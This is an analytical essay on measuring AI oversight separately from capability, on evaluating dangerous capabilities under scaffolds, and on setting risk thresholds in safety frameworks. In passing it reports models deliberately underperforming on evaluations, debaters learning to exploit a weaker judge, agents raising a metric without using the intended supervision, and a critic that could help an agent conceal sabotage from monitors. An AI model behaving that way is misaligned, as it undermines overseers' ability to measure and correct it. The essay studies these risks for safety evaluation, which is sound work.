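*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes R-Judge, a benchmark closer to an overseer's work. A model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, the share of safe records that a model labelled safe correlated only 0.16 with its MMLU score. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, correlated 0.71 with MMLU.

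The measure with the low correlation with capability is the worse one here, because a model that labels every record safe would get a perfect score on it. R-Judge's official score has the opposite flaw. Labelling every record unsafe scores 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell some records apart. Balanced accuracy would give either strategy 50%. It probably correlates with capability because judging well takes ability, so a low correlation can't be the only test of an oversight measure.

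The correlation also depends greatly on the choice of models. It was 0.85, rather than 0.16, in the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Whether a model can answer a question also only weakly predicts whether it can judge someone else's answer to it. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) compared the two abilities question by question, controlling for whether the judged answer was right, and found that most correlations were below 0.3. Even a model's own GPQA score is therefore a poor predictor of which GPQA answers it could check.

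### Measuring what the protocol adds

The most direct measure is how much better the judge does with AI assistance than without it. Anthropic's 2022 experiment used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then grade the results, though this experiment used an answer key instead. Participants scored up to 36 points higher with the assistant than without it, and about 10 points higher than the assistant alone.

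The 36 points are weak evidence of oversight, because people who copied a more knowledgeable assistant would also have improved. The 10 points are better evidence, because copying the assistant could not have helped anyone outscore it. The researchers excluded one participant from each task who had outscored the assistant without help, because the design requires participants who know less than the assistant.

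Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that does not reward a judge for copying. They call it the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(honest) − log p(dishonest).

Here p(honest) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after a model has argued for it, and p(dishonest) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after a model has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 100%. If they are 80% and 60%, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. In OpenTrust, where the judge believes whatever the model argues, both are 100% and the difference is zero, however often the model is right.

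They tried this on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and some of the debaters using a calculator. They used a Brier version of the measure, which simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. The figures below are their results converted back to that difference.

| What the judge had | Honest answers' advantage |
|---|---|
| The question only | 62 points |
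| One argument for one answer | 61 points |
| Consultancy | 14–18 points |
| Debate | 68–71 points |

Debate therefore added 7 to 9 points to the judge's unaided score. The 62 points reflect the judge's own knowledge of mathematics, and a better judge would score higher without any protocol, so only the gain over the same unaided judge can count as debate's effect. The experiment was small, and the dishonest arguments came from models instructed to argue for a wrong answer. A model that deceived without being told to might do it better.

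A recent protocol illustrates why judge accuracy needs this kind of check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two expert models that start with different answers look for the source of their disagreement, and each may then switch to the other's answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, a weaker judge was right 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate.

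According to their own theorem, though, when the experts usually reach agreement, the result depends mainly on them and only slightly on the judge, because the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer. Much of the 12.9-point improvement could therefore be a run-time gain by the experts. Jiang and colleagues assume honest experts and acknowledge that dishonest ones would defeat both protocols. A much better test of oversight would be how often the judge rejects a wrong answer that both experts agree on.

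*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a design closer to that test. A weak judge reads a stronger model's answer, with or without a critic's argument, and the paper measures how well the judge's verdict would work as a training reward. It also cites a 2025 study that compared protocols at a fixed skill gap between overseer and model. Debate had the highest success rate, but every protocol's rate fell as the overseen model became stronger.

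### How much ability a weak supervisor can bring out

Instead of helping the overseer, developers can try to make the strong model learn well from poor supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training models of the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker models. They measured the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

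where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, training has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confidence in its own predictions. No method worked consistently on all the tasks, and results were especially poor for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

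All three terms are task accuracies, so PGR measures capability. Burns and colleagues describe the aim as eliciting knowledge the strong model already has. Dividing by the gap partly adjusts for how strong that model is. But when nobody has true labels for a task, weak supervision is a developer's only way to reach C, so recovering more of the gap means getting a more capable model.

A method can even reach a high PGR without relying on the weak supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents try to raise PGR for small models. On chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97 in five days, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. On mathematics problems, however, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, and on coding problems they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Both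 tricks raise PGR without using the weak model's labels. Wen and colleagues therefore used those two datasets only to check whether ideas found on chat preferences carried over. When they tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems, it added half a point, which was within the noise.

### Two protocols with the same judge accuracy

Suppose a model answers 1,000 contract questions and gets 600 right. A reviewer accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Protocol A has several models work together on each question. This raises the number of right answers to 800 but does not make the reviewer better at telling right from wrong. Protocol B keeps the original answers and shows the reviewer a critic's comments, so the reviewer accepts only 35% of the wrong ones.

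For the PGR row, suppose also that a developer trains the model on the accepted answers and that it becomes exactly as accurate as those answers. The reviewer alone would answer 50% of the questions correctly, and the model would answer 90% correctly if trained on true answers.

| Measure | No protocol | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right before review | 60% | 80% | 60% |
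| Reviewer's verdicts that are correct | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 71% | 86% | 77% |
| PGR | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Right answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted | 30 points | 30 points | 45 points |

The reviewer's accuracy rises by six points under both protocols, but under protocol A this is only because there are fewer wrong answers to catch. PGR and the accuracy of the accepted answers are both higher under protocol A, even though it did not improve the reviewer's checking. Only the first and last rows show which protocol improved the answers and which improved the checking.

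The last row could also mislead if the reviewer sees different answers under each protocol. The 200 errors that remain under protocol A are probably the most convincing ones, so the reviewer might accept 70% of them, and the protocol would seem to harm oversight. Testing the reviewer on the same answers under every protocol avoids this. Debate experiments that assign one right and one wrong answer to the debaters do something similar.

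A paper that claims progress in oversight would therefore need to report:

- the model's accuracy when it answers alone and once, before and after any training
- the whole system's accuracy without the overseer, at matched compute
- the shares of right and wrong answers that the overseer accepts from a fixed set, with and without the protocol
- the same shares when a model is trying to get wrong answers accepted.

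These measurements can show where a gain came from, but a developer can still use better checking, as in protocol B, to train a better model.

Measuring progress in oversight apart from capability requires checking whether capability rose, as well as whether it fell. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train small models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and hallucination. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's score on any of three capability benchmarks. This rules out safety gains that come from weakening the model, but a method that raised safety scores by making the model more capable would pass. Reporting increases in the benchmark scores as well as decreases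 would reveal such gains.

Training can also raise capability and undermine oversight at the same time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Judged by accuracy alone, the training would have looked like a success. As the paper's title indicates, results also depend on the judge, so a protocol that fails with a model as judge may still work with a person.

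## How should evaluators test models with oversight-derived scaffolds?

A critic or a team of agents that makes a model better at useful work may also make it better at harmful work. Developers check for this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or manipulate people. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the AI industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes three common kinds. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of a model already considered safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of an attack, and evaluators compare how often they succeed with and without the model.

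All three can miss a danger if the evaluators' elicitation, meaning their effort to bring out the model's best performance, is weaker than an attacker's. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may score low because it refuses the questions or deliberately underperforms. It may also score low because the evaluators allowed it one attempt, while an attacker would allow it a hundred and use a critic to check them.

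Weak elicitation can mislead evaluators even when they test every model the same way. Suppose an older model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks by itself and a new one solves 28%, so the new model looks no riskier. With a critic, the older model might solve 35% and the new one 50%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that larger models often gain more from such additions than smaller ones.

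Threat simulations give the strongest evidence, but they are too slow to repeat for every scaffold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which novices did biological laboratory work using either language models or only the internet. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google was releasing Gemini 3 Pro by the time it had preliminary results. Evaluators therefore have to test most scaffolds with automated tasks.

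### How much training is a scaffold worth?

A scaffold that adds ten points on one test may matter more than one that adds twenty on another. To put such gains on one scale, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* converts them into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C does as well with a scaffold as a model trained with compute C′ does without it. Then

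compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

For example, process supervision scored about 8 percentage points higher than outcome supervision. In the same experiments, a model with about 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher, 72% instead of 52%. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

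The paper did no experiments of its own and calculated the gains from published results.

| Method | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier picks the best of 100 solutions | Grade-school math | more than 26 | 200 times |
| Verifier trained on steps instead of final answers | Competition mathematics | about 8 | the same |
| Agent that searches, tests its code and reflects on failures | Programming | more than 10 | about 80 times |
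| 1,000 times as many sampled programs | Competitive programming | more than 100 | about 1,000 times |

The first row comes from the verifiers that OpenAI introduced in 2021. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. Training the verifier cost about 0.05% as much as training the original model. These comparisons don't give both sides the same compute at run time. An attacker who needs one good answer could afford to multiply costs by 200, though a company answering millions of questions rarely could.

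Compute-equivalent gain becomes unreliable when extra training compute barely improves a score, because any other improvement then looks enormous. If ten times the compute added only 2 points, a method that added 12 points would have a gain of a million. The estimates for voting, which come from Minerva, a Google model trained further on scientific text, show this problem. Adding voting raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on grade-school math, from 5 to 12 on multiple-choice science questions, and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on a set of harder mathematics problems. The paper describes this last result as implausible.

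A large gain on one test also doesn't mean a model is more capable in general, and the gains from two methods probably can't be multiplied together. The measure doesn't apply to many agent tasks, because no model could do them without a scaffold. These include some of the tasks that matter most for safety, such as operating computers without human help.

Newer estimates are scarce. Eli and Joel, two risk-assessment researchers working with SaferAI, tried to extend the 2023 analysis into a trend over time but concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommended experiments on dangerous-capability benchmarks and on combinations of methods. The estimate of about 30 for CriticGPT is from 2024 and applies only to finding bugs. Today's models already reason at length and check their own work, so a verifier might add less to them than it did to GPT-3. Evaluators therefore have to measure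 the gain again for each new model.

### What developers test now

The simplest scaffold is repeated attempts, and developers already use it. In the hacking tests described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 10 to 50 attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

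1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a challenge on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Evaluators therefore have to give every model the same number of attempts. Google gave the Gemini 2.5 models 50 attempts each on the hardest challenges in one of its tests and gave older models 10 to 30, so part of the apparent progress may come from the additional attempts.

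Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is realistic for hacking because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. The target computer is in effect a nearly perfect verifier. Someone with ten different laboratory protocols, nine of which may fail, could need months to find out which ones work. A good critic or verifier would therefore help more in biology than in hacking.

Google also tested the model on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, using a minimally changed scaffold from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A standard scaffold makes models easier to compare, but a determined expert might build a better one. The 2023 paper on compute-equivalent gain recommends testing dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treating the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

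Evaluations can miss enhancements other than scaffolds. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers underestimate risk because they don't test versions trained specifically for a dangerous task. According to the post, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and there was limited evidence that it was running them. A commenter said that the scaffolds people build after a model's release also matter. The author agreed, but said that some companies already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

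Agent teams have been released to the public without published results for the most dangerous abilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a model that users can run as a single agent or as a team. xAI tested the team on whether it refused harmful requests, flattered users and knew when it was likely to be wrong. But the card reports results for biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation only for the single agent.

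The team's stated confidence was also less accurate than the single agent's, so it would be a worse guide for an overseer. On expert-level questions, the team's calibration error, the typical difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 26 percentage points, compared with 19 for the single agent.

### Is Deep Think riskier than the standard model?

Google's Deep Think mode gives the most direct public evidence on whether a system that uses more computation needs its own risk assessment. It usually outperforms the standard model of the same generation on ordinary benchmarks, such as those in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

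| Test | Generation | Standard model | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 mathematics olympiad | Gemini 2.5 | 31.6% | 60.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro and upgraded Deep Think | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Gemini 3.1 Pro and upgraded Deep Think | 77.1% | 84.6% |

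The olympiad result is striking because Deep Think made one attempt at each problem, while the standard model's score is for the best of 32 attempts. However, Google had given Deep Think additional reinforcement learning and a collection of high-quality mathematical solutions, so parallel reasoning may explain only part of the difference.

In 2025 the risk findings for the two versions differed. Google sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and lower alert thresholds for early warning. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was Google's first model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from it judged that it gave substantially more help than web searches in some stages of an attack. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical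 level, so it added safeguards for the release. Google DeepMind later concluded that the model had not reached that level.

In other areas, Deep Think made less difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for hacking, and the two versions performed about equally well on machine-learning research. The next standard model, Gemini 3 Pro, also soon overtook Deep Think. On one hacking benchmark, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 that November.

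Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because Google ran the hacking tests on the same model with Deep Think on and off. Accounting for the cost of running it, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think on. Even the results with a large budget did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable. A scaffold that helps with olympiad problems can therefore waste an attacker's money, and evaluators can't assume that the most expensive setting is the most dangerous.

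For the other kinds of risk, the card gives results only for Deep Think, and compares some of them with the older Gemini 3 Pro. The average score on machine-learning research rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is the level of a human reference solution. The increase could come from the newer model, from Deep Think or from both. The model stayed below the alert threshold for weapons. But after testing Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google had revised its framework to focus more on expected real-world harm, so we can't tell from the two models' weapons results whether the risk fell.

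According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think without publishing safety results. Google said the upgrade didn't trigger the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had done additional testing and would share it.

The model cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 do not report any dangerous-capability test that used a separate critic, a vote or a judged debate, so they do not show how much these oversight methods would add to the models' dangerous capabilities.

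### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Public tests also use far less computation than developers can devote to a problem they care about. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they did it:

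1. OpenAI gave several famous problems to groups of agents that could run code, read stored web pages and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. About 100 agents worked for roughly 50 hours on a related problem, without viscosity, and solved it.
3. OpenAI moved agents from the other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution.
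4. OpenAI used its Codex system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. A generous test with 50 attempts of a million tokens each would use 50 million tokens, or 1/2,600 of that output. If 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of work for one agent.

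The cost was large, but a wealthy organisation could afford it. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

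OpenAI describes agents communicating with one another but mentions no critic or judge, so the result can't be credited to an oversight protocol. The agents may have criticised one another's ideas in their messages, but OpenAI doesn't say so. The computer check confirmed the proof after the agents had found it, so it didn't help them find it.

Several other things could explain the success. The model was much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched to a further-trained version during the run. People also chose which problem to pursue and gave the agents an important clue. OpenAI reports no comparison with 10,000 agents that could not communicate, or with a smaller team given more time.

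Communication may still have mattered more here than in the debate experiments on short exam questions, because agents that exchange messages can build on one another's partial results, while a vote can only combine finished answers. Evaluators can assess the system's risk without settling this, since the system is equally dangerous whichever part made it work. To learn what a smaller or differently organised team of agents could do, they would have to test the parts separately.

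### Critics that find security holes and debaters that persuade

Hacking is the clearest harmful use of an oversight skill. Many security holes are bugs, and CriticGPT was better than experienced human reviewers at finding inserted bugs. Its false alarms would matter less to an attacker who could test each reported bug automatically and discard the ones that didn't work. Defenders can use the same critic to find and fix holes first, but only in software whose owners run the critic and install the fixes.

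Google found that Deep Think did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking ability. This is only weak evidence about critics, because Deep Think uses parallel reasoning, which differs from training a model to find faults. Evaluators would need to test a model with a critic trained that way.

Debate carries a different risk because debaters learn to persuade. In the experiments with hidden stories, keeping only the most convincing draft of each argument helped the judge when an opponent could reply, but misled the judge when a model argued alone. Someone who wanted to manipulate people could use the same method without the opponent.

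Current manipulation tests do not clearly cover models trained to win debates, or models that draft many messages and send only the most convincing. Google reports no results for either. It did test Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, which changed people's beliefs more than material not written by AI did, with an odds ratio of up to 3.6. If 20% of people changed their minds after reading the other material, that ratio would mean about 47% did so with the model. Gemini 3 Pro had the same maximum, so there is no sign that Deep Think made the newer model more persuasive.

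xAI used a simpler game in which the model tries to get a weaker model to say a secret word within 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games as a single agent. Games against another model are cheap to repeat and could show how much choosing among drafts helps, but evaluators would still need to test whether the chosen drafts also persuade people.

In biology, a scaffold is more dangerous for making the model's own advice reliable than for finding faults in someone else's work. Outside testers found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think sometimes made errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors currently protect against misuse by novices. A verifier that caught them would weaken that protection, even if it added no biological knowledge.

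### A test that separates the scaffold from the model

An evaluator could measure these risks by running the same model on the same tasks under several conditions.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt, with tools | What the model can do without a special scaffold |
| One much longer attempt | The value of more thinking |
| Separate attempts, with a vote on the answer | The voting baseline |
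| Separate attempts, with a verifier choosing | The value of better selection |
| Attempts revised after criticism | The value of a critic |
| A team of agents that exchange messages | The value of communication |
| Separate attempts, counted as solved if any succeeds | The most that perfect selection could achieve |

For tasks that don't allow a vote, such as writing a laboratory plan, the baseline could instead be the same model choosing the best of its own attempts. If the developer has also trained a model with critics or debate, evaluators should test that model first in one ordinary attempt, then under the other conditions. For persuasion, they would compare a single draft with the most convincing of many and measure the effect on real people.

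Every condition except the single ordinary attempt should have the same budget, which must cover the critic's calls, the messages agents read and any failed attempts. Evaluators should build and adjust the scaffolds on practice tasks, then freeze them and test them on held-out tasks that neither the evaluators nor the model has seen. They should also check for refusals and deliberate underperformance, since a critic that refuses to help could make a dangerous scaffold look useless.

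Evaluators need to test scaffolds on more tasks than developers often use. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 3 of 13 hard challenges in one hacking test. With so few tasks, the data are consistent with a true success rate from about 5% to 54%, so a scaffold could double that rate without producing a clear difference in the results.

Evaluators should also repeat each condition at several budgets that reflect what different attackers could afford. The amounts below are illustrative and assume $50 per million output tokens, the price implied by Willison's calculation.

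| Attacker | Budget per task | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One person without specialist help | $100 | 2 million |
| A small skilled group | $10,000 | 200 million |
| A well-funded organisation | $1 million | 20 billion |

Few evaluators would have the budget to run the last row on more than a handful of tasks. They could run the full set at the two smaller budgets, try the most promising scaffold on a few tasks at the largest, and report whether its success rate was still rising. If it was, the result is a lower bound, and the developer has to decide how large a margin to leave.

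Suppose that at $10,000 per task, a model choosing among its own attempts picks a sound laboratory plan for 20% of tasks. A verifier picks a sound plan for 33%, and at least one attempt is sound for 38%. The verifier then adds 13 percentage points at the same spending. The developer should report 33% as what a small skilled group could achieve with that verifier, and 38% as the upper limit for any way of choosing among the same attempts. For hacking tasks, the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt would be the realistic figure, because the attacker can see which attempt worked.

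For each kind of attacker, the results should list the budget, time, expertise and type of access that the best scaffold required. Some scaffolds take months of expert work to build, while others are free to download. An attacker who uses a developer's online service may run into usage limits and monitoring, especially when running thousands of agents. Someone who has the model's weights faces neither and can also train the model further.

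## Where should risk thresholds sit when scaffolds keep improving?

Developers use dangerous-capability tests to decide how heavily to protect a model. They set a capability threshold in advance, along with the safeguards a model at that level needs. A model that scores well below the threshold can be released with ordinary protections, but one that reaches it has to wait until the stronger safeguards are ready.

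Anthropic's first safety framework followed this plan. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards and committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

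Anthropic's newer *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, is looser. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

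Thresholds still determine which protections Anthropic plans to use. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the models' weights.

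### Models that are safe because they are weak

An argument that a model is too weak to cause harm covers only the scaffolds its evaluators considered. Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of producing a sound laboratory plan. In January, a model succeeds in 12% of single attempts, and the developer releases it with light safeguards. In June, someone publishes a free verifier that is nine times as likely to accept a sound plan as a flawed one. Of the plans it accepts, 55% are sound. The model and verifier together now exceed the threshold, though the model's weights are the same as in January, and the developer may not know that anything has changed.

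A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can still add safeguards as scaffolds improve. It can't do that once the weights are public, so a test before release has to allow for every scaffold that people might build later.

The same kind of argument supports a much larger claim about Anthropic's models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether the models in use in July 2026 might cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was relatively light and relied only on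 Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also makes claims about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether Anthropic would catch them. The first limitation it lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. If they do, the case would depend on the evidence about alignment and monitoring, which METR found less convincing.

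A scaffold could weaken the first claim too. A critic that stops an agent from making careless mistakes in its research might also stop it from making mistakes that would reveal its sabotage. Here the developer usually builds the scaffold itself and can test the whole system before giving it to internal agents, whereas in misuse cases the scaffold may come from a stranger.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic accepts that an argument about misalignment may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but does not expect this to be sufficient for long. It expects that developers will later need restrictions on what AI systems can do inside the company, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive.

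That point may be near. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities with these tasks. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. That conclusion relied on trends and information from Anthropic as well as on the tests.

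### How low should the alert level be?

A developer can leave room for later scaffolds by acting at an alert level below the threshold. The filtering formula from the discussion of critics shows how far below. The result depends on how many times as often the verifier accepts right answers as wrong ones. Call that ratio k. If the threshold is a success rate of T, a model reaches it with the verifier's help when its success rate in single attempts is

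alert level = T / (T + k(1 − T)).

With a threshold of 50% and k = 9, the alert level is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5), or 10%. With a threshold of 20% and the same verifier, the alert level is 2.7%. The table uses a threshold of 50%. Its last column gives the number of tasks a model would have to fail, with no successes, before an evaluator could be 95% confident that the model's success rate was below the alert level.

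| How many times as often the verifier accepts right answers (k) | Alert level for single attempts | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no use as a filter) | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 11 |
| 9 | 10% | 29 |
| 19 | 5% | 59 |
| 99 | 1% | 299 |

Low alert levels therefore need tests with many tasks. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 13 hard hacking challenges. Even if the model had failed all of them, the result could not have shown that its true success rate was below 10%.

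The ratios in the middle of the table are realistic, at least for mathematics. NVIDIA's measurements of its proof verifiers imply a ratio of 2.4 for the public model, 6.9 for the version trained on examples, and 17 for its strictest rule. The corresponding alert levels would be 29%, 13% and 6%. The last figure is based on only two wrongly accepted proofs. If the true error rate were twice as high, that alert level would be 11%. Nobody has published similar figures for verifiers of laboratory plans, which are harder to check.

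A strict verifier also means the attacker needs more attempts. A model that is right 6% of the time would need about 48 attempts, on average, to get one proof past NVIDIA's strictest rule. That is a small number for an attacker who needs only one good plan. But if verifiers could improve without limit, the alert level would fall towards zero and every model would need the strongest safeguards. A developer therefore has to decide how good a verifier and how large a budget to prepare for.

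The formula assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every task. Suppose a model always solves 10 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 90. Its average is 10%, and a verifier can't raise it by selecting among the model's answers, because the model never produces a correct one on the other 90 tasks. An evaluator can detect this by running each task many times. If 50 attempts at each task produce a success on fewer than half of the tasks, no method of choosing among those attempts can bring the model to the 50% threshold, though a critic that helps the model revise its answers might.

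Developers can use a smaller margin if they test with the best verifier already available. If today's verifier has a ratio of 3 and the developer wants to allow for a ratio of 9, the margin only has to cover a further tripling of the measured odds of success. The alert level is then 25% for the score with today's verifier, instead of 10% for single attempts. Both levels are equally cautious, but the higher rate is easier to measure, and the test also captures any unexpected effects of combining the model and verifier.

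### What false alarms cost

Suppose a developer tests twelve models with single-attempt success rates of 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 30, 36, 44 and 55%. The best verifier to appear before the next round of tests may have a ratio of 3 or 9. The threshold is again 50%.

| Alert level | Models needing safeguards | Result if k = 3 | Result if k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 dangerous models missed | 7 dangerous models missed |
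| 25% | 4 | No errors | 4 dangerous models missed |
| 10% | 8 | 4 false alarms | No errors |
| 5% | 10 | 6 false alarms | 2 false alarms |

Each false alarm delays a product or puts filters on a model that didn't need them. The filters will also block some legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers. If alarms are often false, staff may start to treat the next one as a formality.

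Whether the safeguards are worthwhile depends on how likely the better verifier is to appear before the next test. If the chance is 20%, they are worthwhile when the harm they would prevent is more than five times the burden they impose. Safeguards against a weapon that could kill thousands of people easily meet that condition, but safeguards against minor hacking may not.

Google added extra safeguards against the use of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for weapons in response to roughly this kind of false alarm. The precaution still looks reasonable, since Google had to decide before it had the better evidence.

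A developer can limit the cost of false alarms by responding in stages. It could first give a model that reaches the 10% level a fuller test with critics, verifiers and many attempts, then add the expensive safeguards only if the model did well on that test. Anthropic suggests something similar for automated research, where earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding precautions. The staged approach works only if the developer finishes the fuller test before release.

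### What safety frameworks require

The main frameworks recognise that scaffolds matter, but they give developers much freedom to decide how large a margin to leave. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets evaluators use new scaffolds as soon as they appear, but outsiders have no fixed number to check the result against.

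Some of Anthropic's thresholds limit which scaffolds count. One way for models to reach the threshold for automated AI research is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A team of agents that could do the work only at a hundred times the cost would not meet this condition, but the same team could if it became cheaper to run. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is based on a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, so evaluators should give the model the sort of scaffold such a team could build.

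Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it promises a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Neither condition explicitly covers a new scaffold for an old model, so a verifier published the day after a report could go unassessed for up to six months. The May 2025 policy was more direct: Anthropic would reassess a model once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

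In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would test models with the best scaffolds then available and treat the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. The framework covered agent systems that substantially advanced what AI could do, as well as new models. It did not set a numerical margin for the remaining uncertainty.

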